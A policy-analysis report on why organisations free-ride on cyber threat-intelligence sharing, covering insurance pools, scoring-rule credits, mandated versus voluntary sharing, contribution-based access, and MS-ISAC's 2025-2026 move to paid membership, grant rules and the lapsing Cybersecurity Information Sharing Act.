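*A Coalitional Cyber-Insurance Framework for a Common Platform* (Vakilinia and Sengupta, 2018) proposes insuring a piece of software that all members use. Its example of the risk is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that left around half a million secure web servers vulnerable when it became public in 2014.

Each member promises a fixed amount. If attackers exploit a new flaw, the members that escape the attack pay, and the victims divide the money equally. If ten members each promise $1,000, a single victim receives $9,000. If there are five victims, each receives $1,000, and if attackers hit all ten members, nobody receives anything. A victim has to prove how the attackers got in before it can claim, which reveals the flaw. It also has a reason to do so quickly, because further victims would reduce its payment. The scheme is one of the few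 that reward a firm for admitting a breach, although the payment has to outweigh the embarrassment.

A member that finds the flaw before anyone attacks receives nothing. It only avoids the risk of paying $1,000 or becoming a victim itself.

Vakilinia and Sengupta calculate that, in one case, every member can expect to gain money from the pool. Identical members cannot all expect to gain, because the pool pays out exactly what it takes in. The calculation assumes that each member has an even chance of being a victim, however many victims there are, but with one victim among ten identical members, the chance is only one in ten. Identical members can still benefit if they dislike risk or if the pool leads them to share warnings sooner.

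The members' promises have to be equal, so the lowest offer sets the amount for everyone, and a firm could sabotage the pool by offering almost nothing. If a small firm offers $1,000 and two large ones offer $100,000 each, all three are limited to $1,000. Vakilinia and Sengupta solve this by adding layers. All three firms insure one another for $1,000, and the two large ones insure each other for another $99,000. If attackers hit the small firm and one large firm, the other large firm pays each victim $500 from the first layer and the large victim another $99,000 from the second.

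Another version pays only the first victim to report. This speeds up warnings, but later victims get no compensation. In a large pool, the payment may also exceed the cost of a minor breach, which could tempt a member to leave a test server exposed and wait for an attack. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues reject fines that go to breach victims.

### Paying when a report proves right

Instead of judging a report when it arrives, a centre can wait to see whether it proves right. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* develops a rule of this kind, called temporal value assignment, for banks that train a shared model to detect money laundering. Each bank regularly states how likely it thinks each transaction is to be illicit. Once investigators establish the truth, the bank receives credit of

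Σₜ γ^(T − t) × C × [1 − (ŷₜ − y)²].

Here T is the date of confirmation, ŷₜ is the bank's reported probability at an earlier date t that the transaction was illicit, and y is 1 if it was illicit and 0 if it was not. C is the value at stake, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The part in square brackets is a proper scoring rule, which means that a member maximises its expected credit by reporting exactly what it believes. Suppose a sharing centre used the rule for threat intelligence, and a member believed that an address had a 70 per cent chance of being malicious. If it reports 70 per cent, its score is 0.91 if the address turns out to be malicious and 0.51 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.79. Reporting 50 per cent would lower the average to 0.75, and reporting 100 per cent would lower it to 0.70. In one of the paper's examples, a bank has three suspicions with probabilities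 of 60, 70 and 80 per cent. Honest reports earn 2.39C on average, while reports a fifth lower earn 2.33C. (The paper prints 2.357C, which doesn't follow from its rule.)

The rule also rewards early warnings, though less directly than the paper suggests. With γ at 0.9, a correct report counts for 0.9 if made one period before confirmation, but only 0.59 if made five periods before. An early reporter still earns more in total because it receives credit in every period until confirmation. A reporter that is certain and right for five periods earns about 3.7C, compared with 0.9C for one period.

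A centre that adopted the rule would also have to score false alarms. The paper describes banks as earning credit when investigators confirm that a transaction is illicit, but if a centre scored only confirmed threats, members would do best to report 100 per cent for everything. Scoring everything, however, gives high scores to members that do no work. If 1 per cent of addresses are malicious, a member that reports 1 per cent for all of them has an average score of 0.99. The centre could fix this by paying only for improvement over that baseline.

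The proof that members report honestly also requires that a member's own report not affect whether the truth is later revealed. This is doubtful for threat intelligence, because members who block an address as soon as they hear about it may never learn whether it would have attacked them. The most effective warnings could therefore go unpaid. A centre could check reports by running a few monitored decoy systems that don't block the reported addresses.

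In the paper, the credit lowers a member's regulatory penalties and improves its access to the shared model, so it doesn't have to be money. A voluntary sharing centre can't reduce penalties unless a regulator cooperates, but it can control access.

### Why compulsory sharing may achieve little

A government could also simply require organisations to share. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* compares this with voluntary schemes in a participation game with two stages. Institutions first decide whether to join, each knowing only its own size, costs, data quality and sensitivity to leaks. Members then decide what to report. An institution joins if

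improvement in detection − compliance cost − leakage cost + credit ≥ 0.

Members have a reason to withhold their suspicions because reporting one can lead to costly investigations and delays that annoy customers. The reporting bank bears these problems, while every member benefits from better detection. Stronger competition gives members more reason to stay silent, since annoyed customers can easily move to a rival.

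The researchers simulated the arrangements with synthetic money-laundering data from seven markets, treating each market as one institution. The last column gives welfare as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Institutions taking part | Illicit transactions missed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | – | 21.9% | 53.7% |
| Compulsory, no credit | All | 21.4% | 56.4% |
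| Voluntary, no credit | 5 of 7 | 20.7% | 61.8% |
| Voluntary, with credit | 7 of 7 | 10.4% | 87.3% |
| Full and honest sharing | All | 6.8% | 100% |

Compulsory sharing barely improved on no sharing because the law could force institutions to take part but not to report honestly. The shared model was trained on distorted reports, while members still had to pay for compliance. Honest reporting mattered more than the number of members. With credit, welfare was still 74.1 per cent when only two markets, the US and China, took part.

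Every form of sharing does better than none in these figures, so they do not show the "backfiring" in the paper's title. That result comes from a theorem about strong competition, under which voluntary sharing without credit does worse than no sharing. This is hard to reconcile with voluntary membership, because a bank that did worse as a member could leave and use its own model. The paper makes the same argument for the case without competition. Another part of the theorem shows that compulsory sharing, even when full and honest, can do worse than a voluntary scheme with credit once competitive costs are high enough.

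The size of the effect is uncertain. In the detection tests, the researchers imposed the underreporting by scaling down what members sent by a fifth, so it did not result from the simulated banks' choices. They state that their approach also applies to threat intelligence but did not test it there. A requirement to report confirmed breaches might work better than one to share suspicions, since a regulator can check later whether a breach occurred.

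### Making access depend on contribution

The strongest sanction available to most centres is to stop sending intelligence to members that don't share. This can work even without rewards if members expect to deal with one another for a long time. Suppose a member of a large centre receives intelligence worth 10 a month and spends 4 a month on sharing its own. Keeping quiet for a month saves 4, but there is a chance q that the centre notices and expels the member for good. An expelled member loses its net gain of 6 a month but still benefits from leakage, which is worth 10λ. If it values each month at δ times the month before, it keeps sharing as long as

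4 ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ) × (6 − 10λ).

With δ at 0.99 and no leakage, the centre needs only a 0.7 per cent chance of noticing a silent member each month, because a member that is caught loses so much. At 50 per cent leakage, the chance has to be about 4 per cent. At 60 per cent or more, the threat of expulsion doesn't work however closely the centre watches, because an expelled member is no worse off than one that shares. Milder punishments need much better monitoring. If the centre only suspended a member for one month, it would have to catch 67 per cent of silent members even without leakage.

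The threat of expulsion also has to be believable. If the remaining members expel a silent member, they lose its fee and anything it might have shared later, so they may prefer to forgive it. A member that expects to be forgiven has little to fear. The centre loses less by delaying a silent member's access than by expelling it.

The harder problem is to avoid punishing members that had nothing to report. Suppose a centre requires at least one useful item a year and discoveries occur at random. A member that averages three a year has a 5 per cent chance of finding none in a given year, but a small member that averages one has a 37 per cent chance. Requiring one item every three years would cut the small member's risk to 5 per cent. The centre could also set a lower minimum for smaller members.

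Another problem with minimum contributions is that a member gains nothing from exceeding them. If the minimum is one item a year, a member that finds three could report one and save the others for the next two years, by which time they might be useless. Giving members better access for each additional item avoids this, but the centre then has to compare items.

The prototype by Reittinger and colleagues makes access conditional on rating purchases, a task that is easier to check. Members that don't rate enough of their purchases can't buy or upload anything until they catch up. Members can also earn a marketing label to show to customers by reaching a minimum number of sales or purchases, or by belonging for a minimum period. Participants thought the label should last a year and then need renewal, like a security certificate. They also suggested requiring ten ratings. The researchers recommend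 a low sales requirement, since a member has little control over how much others buy. Two members could trade worthless items to qualify, so the centre would have to look for pairs that buy unusually often from each other.

In *Contribution-based Federated Learning in Cybersecurity*, Sharma, Agrawal and Singh (2026) model competing firms that invest in security and jointly train an attack detector without exchanging raw data. How well the detector works depends on overall participation and on the quality of each firm's own contribution, so the incentive to contribute is built into the technology. They find that this can reduce free-riding and support sharing even in competitive markets.

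Better detection is a convenient reward because it needs no cash, but it is worth less to firms that expect smaller losses from attacks. Suppose the detector stops 90 per cent of attacks for firms that contribute good data and 70 per cent for the rest, and contributing costs 4. Contributing is then worthwhile for a firm that expects to lose 100 without the detector, because the better version saves it an extra 20, but not for a firm that expects to lose 10, which would save only an extra 2.

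### What security professionals say would persuade them

These models assume that firms respond to payoffs. The interviews by Reittinger and colleagues suggest that trust may matter at least as much. Of the 15 professionals they interviewed, 14 distrusted the recipients of shared intelligence and 13 doubted that sharing would benefit their organisation. Only four mentioned a lack of time, and two mentioned European data-protection law.

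Payment could address doubts about the benefits of sharing, and several participants saw it that way; one said it would help justify sharing to management. It is less clear that money would overcome distrust, because participants mainly feared that news of an incident would become public. They wanted to know that everyone in the group was trustworthy, but did not want other members to know which organisation had supplied an item. One insisted that no invoice name the buyer or the seller.

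The prototype therefore lets members trade under lasting pseudonyms. A trustee checks their identities and handles deposits but can't see who buys what. Ratings and minimum contributions can work here because each pseudonym builds up a record. Insurance is harder to add because a victim has to prove that it suffered a breach.

Some participants already shared intelligence in closed groups by email, Slack or Telegram. They reported that the exchange often slowed because they lacked anonymity and received little in return. This is direct evidence that silent members discourage active ones, though it comes from only a few people.

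After building the prototype, the researchers had security professionals try it in 14 sessions. Participants said the incentives made them more willing to share, and one called payments "a major driver for activity". Managers cared most about whether sharing would be worthwhile overall, while technical staff wanted it to take less time and effort. Eleven of the 14 had also taken part in the interviews, so they were partly judging features they had asked for. The sample was mostly European and probably included too many organisations that already shared.

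Nobody in the sessions had to disclose a real breach, spend their organisation's money or get approval from its lawyers. Their answers therefore can't show how many more useful reports a reward would produce, whether members would pad their submissions to earn it, or whether the effect would last. The researchers had planned to observe a community using the platform for several months, but privacy constraints prevented this. An existing sharing centre could test the effect by offering a reward to a randomly chosen half of its members and comparing how many verified reports each half submitted over the following year.

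## What operating programmes show about fees and membership

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments in the United States, has probably come closest to a real test of participation fees. It was free for about two decades and started charging in 2025. Within eight months its membership fell by about 70 per cent, but the amount of data it collected from members' systems fell only slightly. Most of the organisations that left had probably contributed little. Many also could not afford the fee, or the equipment they needed to contribute.

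### From free to paid membership

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, runs MS-ISAC for states, cities, school districts, hospitals, police departments and other public bodies. In March 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut $10 million from the centre's funding, about half its budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. CIS kept the services running at a cost of about $1 million a month.

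Members had little time to find the money. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) introduced the fee on 23 June 2025 and gave them until 30 September to sign up. Many states' budget years begin on 1 July, so those states had already decided what to spend. CIS offered eighteen months of membership for the price of twelve to single organisations that registered by the end of August, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*.

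The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives the lowest and highest rates for single organisations and two of the rates for whole states. (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial governments.)

| Membership | Size | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Single organisation | Operating budget under $25 million | $1,495 |
| Single organisation | Operating budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
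| Statewide | Under 1 million people | $175,000 |
| Statewide | 15 to 25 million people | $850,000 |

Organisations in the lowest tier that cannot afford the fee can apply for a free first year. A statewide membership covers every eligible public body in the state and, for the smallest states, costs less than 118 separate memberships at the lowest rate. A town that buys its own membership loses little if its state buys one later, because CIS refunds or credits the unused part of the town's fee.

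Besides threat intelligence, the fee covers help with incidents and round-the-clock support from security analysts. Members can pay extra for a network sensor called Albert, which costs at least $930 a month, or for protection for individual computers, which costs $54 to $72 a year each. Since October 2025, only members have been able to buy or renew these extras.

### Who stayed and who left

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended, including all 56 states and territories (counting Washington, D.C.). About eight months later it had 5,618, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local organisations with their own memberships and 2,895 that belonged through a statewide purchase. CIS's chief executive, John Gilligan, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success" in the circumstances and said the result was close to the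 centre's projections.

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and concluded that membership did not offer a good return on investment. Colorado and Michigan also left. Virginia was negotiating a smaller agreement, and Connecticut had found the money but was unsure whether it could continue.

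Kentucky compared the fee with what membership would add to its existing defences, which is the kind of decision the coalition models describe. Washington's decision fits the models less well, because an organisation with a fixed budget may have to leave even if membership is worth far more than it costs. Lack of money was probably a common reason for leaving, since 73 per cent of the government organisations in CIS's 2024 security survey named insufficient funding as a concern.

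Statewide purchases let one decision cover hundreds of organisations. Tennessee's state government, for example, offered every local government in the state a year's membership from 1 October 2025 (*Cyber Communication 2025*, 2025). StateTech (2026) counted 11 such purchases by February 2026. By June there were 15, and the National Association of Counties gave the number as 16 in November. But one state's budget crisis can then remove hundreds of members at once.

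Most local bodies did not enrol even when their state had paid. CIS says statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 organisations, more than the centre ever had when membership was free, but only about a tenth of that number had enrolled by June. The two figures may come from different months, but the gap is too large for timing alone to explain. CIS puts the cost for a state of 15 to 25 million people at $400 to $900 for each organisation covered. If only a tenth enrolled, the state would be paying $4,000 to $9,000 for each one that did, several times the lowest single fee.

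Enrolment was low even before the 70 per cent fall, and some of the fall may be a correction of the membership list. The states with statewide memberships have 38 per cent of the US population. If they also have 38 per cent of eligible public bodies, about 74,000 bodies are eligible nationally, and a quarter of them belonged when membership was free. Moving to paid membership required everyone to sign up again, which would have removed organisations that had joined years earlier and lost interest. Thousands had neither cancelled nor paid by June, and CIS had started removing those that used few of its services.

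The number of single-organisation members could still change considerably. Those that took the eighteen-month offer will make their first renewal decision between late December 2026 and the end of February 2027. Small organisations with a free first year will also have to start paying. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* reported around 3,000 single members in early 2026, compared with about 2,700 in June, though some may have moved to a statewide membership.

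### Why data collection held up

MS-ISAC gathers much of its intelligence automatically. By June 2026 it was receiving data from roughly 400,000 protected computers and other devices, nearly 1,100 network sensors and thousands of users of a service that blocks malicious web domains. All three sources had shrunk slightly. If the members that left had contributed as much on average as those that stayed, the centre would have lost about 70 per cent of its data. If the actual loss was 5 per cent, each remaining member would have been contributing, on average, about 44 times as much as each one that left. If it was 10 per cent, each would have been contributing about 21 times as much.

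Contributions were already concentrated among a few members before the fee. At most 6 per cent of the original members could have had a network sensor, even if every sensor belonged to a different organisation. CIS also reported that the number of subscribers to its real-time feeds had grown from a few hundred to over 7,500 since late 2020. Many more organisations were therefore taking intelligence from the centre than supplying data through a network sensor.

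This pattern fits a membership made up largely of consumers, but the consumers may have had little choice. An Albert sensor costs over $11,000 a year, more than seven times the lowest membership fee. A poor town is less likely to have a sensor and less likely to be able to pay for membership. A small budget could explain both why a town contributed nothing and why it left, even if it never decided to free-ride.

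The centre may also eventually lose more data than the figures show. CIS let organisations keep a paid service until its contract ended, so some sensors could keep reporting after their owners left. Members with federally funded protection for their computers could keep it at no extra cost until 30 September 2026. CIS had also added nearly 300,000 protected devices since mid-2021, which may have hidden some losses.

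A count of devices also leaves out reports that people choose to make, such as a school district calling about an unfamiliar fraud. When MS-ISAC helps one member with a new kind of attack, it alerts the others. With fewer members, it will hear about fewer attacks first-hand, and the first victim of a new attack may be a small organisation.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS)'s *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* concludes that the change to fees had a minimal effect on MS-ISAC's cyber threat intelligence (CTI), and that some aspects improved. CIS has an obvious interest in saying so, but it admits that staff cuts initially harmed analysis and distribution. The paper also gives a good example of a large volume of data adding little value. Federal sources had supplied over 35 per cent of the data MS-ISAC took in, but on average less than 2 per cent of that federal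 data was both unique and shareable. CIS dropped several sources in a clean-up that it says greatly reduced false alarms.

The centre therefore seems to have lost many recipients and few suppliers. Removing those recipients saves money on incident response and support, where each extra user needs staff time, but almost none on an automated feed. Membership fell by 12,956 organisations. If the feed alone was worth $500 a year to each of them, they have lost about $6.5 million a year in protection that the centre could have provided at very little cost.

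### Charging by size

MS-ISAC bases its fees on an organisation's budget. Health-ISAC, the sharing centre for the health sector, bases its fees on annual revenue and gives every tier the same benefits. It charges $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue under $100 million and $10,000 for those with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion. An earlier price list, with the same rates for smaller organisations, had a top rate of $95,000 for revenue above $100 billion. The table applies the two centres' rates to hypothetical organisations.

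| Organisation | Annual fee | Fee per $1 million of budget or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Town with a budget of $5 million | $1,495 | $299 |
| County with a budget of $2 billion | $29,995 | $15 |
| Clinic with revenue of $5 million | $2,400 | $480 |
| Hospital group with revenue of $500 million | $10,000 | $20 |
| Insurer with revenue of $120 billion | $95,000 | $0.79 |

Under the half rule, fees are proportional to benefits, so if benefits rose in proportion to revenue, the insurer would pay 24,000 times as much as the clinic. At these rates it pays 40 times as much. Large organisations therefore have good reason to stay, which helps the centre if they also find the most attacks. Fees take up a larger share of the budget at the smallest organisations than at any others.

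Size is hard to misreport, but it is a poor measure of how much a particular member gains. Two states with the same population pay MS-ISAC the same, even if one has excellent defences of its own and the other has almost none. The better-protected state may have more to share, but it also has more reason to leave. Kentucky's decision is consistent with this, although one state is weak evidence.

Neither price list includes a reward for detecting threats. At MS-ISAC, organisations that contribute sensor data pay extra for the sensor, whereas Vakilinia and Sengupta's scheme would pay them for what the sensor detected. The monitoring they get in return may be reason enough to buy one. Reducing the membership fee for organisations with a sensor would be a simple way to recognise the value of their data to everyone else.

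Leakage also limits what MS-ISAC can charge for intelligence alone, because non-members can get some of it free, usually after a delay. The centre posts security advisories on its website, typically within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and publishes some analysis about two weeks after members receive it. Its free feed contains indicators from open sources and indicators it no longer sees in members' active cases.

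How much this delay matters depends on how long an item stays useful. Suppose its value falls steadily to zero over 30 days. An outsider that receives it after three days gets 90 per cent of the benefit, so a member that contributes nothing would pay at most the remaining 10 per cent for earlier access. If the delay is two weeks, the outsider gets 53 per cent and the member would pay up to 47 per cent. An indicator that is useful for only one day is worth nothing to the outsider after either delay, so the member would pay up to its full value.

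In early 2026 Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at the Center for Internet Security (CIS), described a free programme called MS-ISAC Connect that would let any organisation meet peers, attend events and use any data the centre produced. Taken literally, this would mean the membership fee paid only for services. The offer in CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership* is now narrower, giving applicants free access to Connect's community and awareness resources while they complete the steps for membership.

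Services and other private advantages may therefore explain much of why members pay. According to Cybersecurity Dive, insurers take membership of a sharing centre into account, so leaving can make cyber insurance harder to afford or claim on. An outsider who receives a leaked warning doesn't get this insurance advantage with it.

The fees have not yet had to cover the centre's full costs. In June 2026 the lowest tier had 1,592 members, 254 of them with free or discounted membership. At the standard rate, the other 1,338 would bring in $2.0 million a year, about a tenth of the centre's budget before the cuts. CIS was still subsidising MS-ISAC and would not say for how long. Raising fees to replace the subsidy could set off the kind of chain exit described earlier.

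MS-ISAC's experience also casts doubt on a simple reading of Tosh and colleagues' advice to attract members first and charge them once most have joined. In their model, a full centre keeps every member until the charge exceeds a common limit. MS-ISAC attracted thousands of members while it was free, but their budgets and needs varied so widely that under a single fee schedule some stayed and many others left.

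### Who may pay the fee with federal money

Members initially could not use federal grants to help pay for membership. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security barred recipients of its State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program from spending the money on MS-ISAC services. North Dakota's chief information security officer told StateScoop that he had hoped to buy a statewide membership with grant money.

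On 16 June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, partly relaxed the rule. StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services* explains that recipients could now buy individual services from membership organisations. They still could not pay a membership fee for a bundle of services, because FEMA could not match the fee to the cost of each service. Researchers have the same difficulty inferring the value of threat intelligence from MS-ISAC's membership figures.

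Under the June rule, governments could use grants to buy sensors and monitoring, which commercial companies also sell, but not membership of the group that pooled the results. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) sold these services only to members, so a town had to pay the membership fee from other funds before it could spend its grant on a CIS sensor. In *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*, CIS promised to look for ways to make membership eligible. It later announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that governments could use the grants for membership as well.

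This may help only briefly, because the grant programme is in its final year. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reported that restoring it was state technology chiefs' main request to Congress. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has instead introduced a bill to give MS-ISAC $50 million a year directly. Direct funding suits a shared feed, because the centre can add another recipient at almost no cost. Grants make more sense for incident response and sensors, because they let governments choose the services they need.

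### Free access and compulsory contributions

Free services can still lose members. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free federal service, lost about two-thirds of its non-federal participants between 2020 and 2024, while MS-ISAC, also free, had thousands of members. One likely reason for the difference is that MS-ISAC provided analysts, incident help and other services, while AIS mainly provided a stream of indicators that each participant had to process for itself.

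AIS's yearly volume collapsed after one participant left, whereas MS-ISAC's data fell only slightly when it lost most of its members. Losing one large contributor can reduce the supply of intelligence more than losing thousands of consumers, so a centre should monitor contributors and consumers separately.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, takes the opposite approach to AIS by making access depend on contribution. Members must submit a minimum amount of intelligence to keep their place, and the alliance gives more credit to submissions with more useful context. Security companies can meet such a requirement fairly easily because their products detect attacks on thousands of customers every day. They also compete with one another, so each has a strong reason to insist that its rivals contribute.

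The same minimum contribution rule would fail at MS-ISAC because it would exclude many of the organisations that most need help. A village library or small school district may have nothing to report for years. MS-ISAC could more sensibly require large members to report confirmed incidents and ask small members only to allow automatic collection where CIS pays for the equipment.

### Legal protection and the cost of sharing

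The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes sharing less risky for the finder without any payment from the centre. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and exempts information given to the government from disclosure under public-records laws.

In the earlier example, A's warning is worth 17 to B and C together, so the half rule pays A 8.5. Suppose sharing costs A 4 in staff time and carries a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost 600. The lawsuit risk adds an expected cost of 6, which raises A's cost to 10. That is more than the 8.5 payment, so A withholds the warning. If the Act removes the risk, A shares and gains 4.5. Without the Act, B and C would have to pay A at least 10 between them.

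A centre can reduce some of these costs by contract. Under the Center for Internet Security's *Terms and Conditions for Multi-State Information Sharing & Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) Membership*, a member can retract data it has shared. The centre must then delete its copies and, where applicable, tell other members and federal partners to do the same. This helps if somebody includes a citizen's name by mistake, but recipients will still know what they have read, and outsiders can still sue because they aren't party to the contract.

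Congress gave the Act a ten-year life. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A stopgap bill in September 2026 extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Business groups then asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

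On 8 December 2026, three days before the deadline, the House introduced another stopgap bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027. The bill included an extension, but Congress had not yet passed it. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) noted that the Act had already lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and a longer renewal may then be easier.

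Short extensions can discourage sharing even when the Act is in force. Suppose automated reporting costs a company 24 to set up and brings a net gain of 2 a month while legal protection lasts. The company needs a year to recover the setup cost, but the September extension guaranteed protection for only about ten weeks. A company that already has the system will probably keep using it, while one still deciding may wait. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security firm's head of policy, who called short-term renewals "counterproductive" for this kind of cooperation.

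Industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse in the Act could reduce sharing, but there is little public data on how much sharing fell during past lapses. The first lapse would be hard to study through MS-ISAC because it began just as federal funding ended and the fee took effect, and any of the three could have caused a drop in reports. The fee probably mattered more than the lapse to MS-ISAC's public-sector members, since the Act's liability protection applies mainly to private companies. A centre for a private industry could learn more by comparing the number of voluntary reports in the weeks before, during and after each lapse.

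### What a centre should measure

A centre needs several years of records to tell free-riding apart from lack of money, bad luck and legal caution, so it should start collecting them before it changes its fees. One useful source on MS-ISAC's members was the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a yearly self-assessment of their defences. Several federal grants required recipients to complete it until FEMA dropped the requirement in June 2026. Without such a record, a centre can see what members share but not whether they are cutting back on their own security.

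Breaches that become public are especially informative because they show the centre when a member had something to share but didn't report it. The checklist covers the four kinds of free-riding described at the start.

| Behaviour | Data to collect | Warning sign | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out and relying on leakage | Reasons for leaving or refusing; non-members' use of free material; how soon members' intelligence becomes public | Former members rely heavily on free material although they could afford the fee | No money in this year's budget; good defences of their own |
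| Joining and only consuming | Items each member receives and submits; its size and sensors; its publicly known breaches | A member often has breaches that it did not report | Too few staff; legal advice against sharing |
| Submitting worthless material | Share of each member's items that are new, correct and still useful on arrival | Many submissions, few of which recipients can use | Honest mistakes; a new type of threat that others don't yet recognise |
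| Cutting its own security | Yearly security spending and staff; time taken to install fixes; number of working sensors | Spending and detection both fall after joining | Shared intelligence has made the same protection cheaper; a general budget cut |
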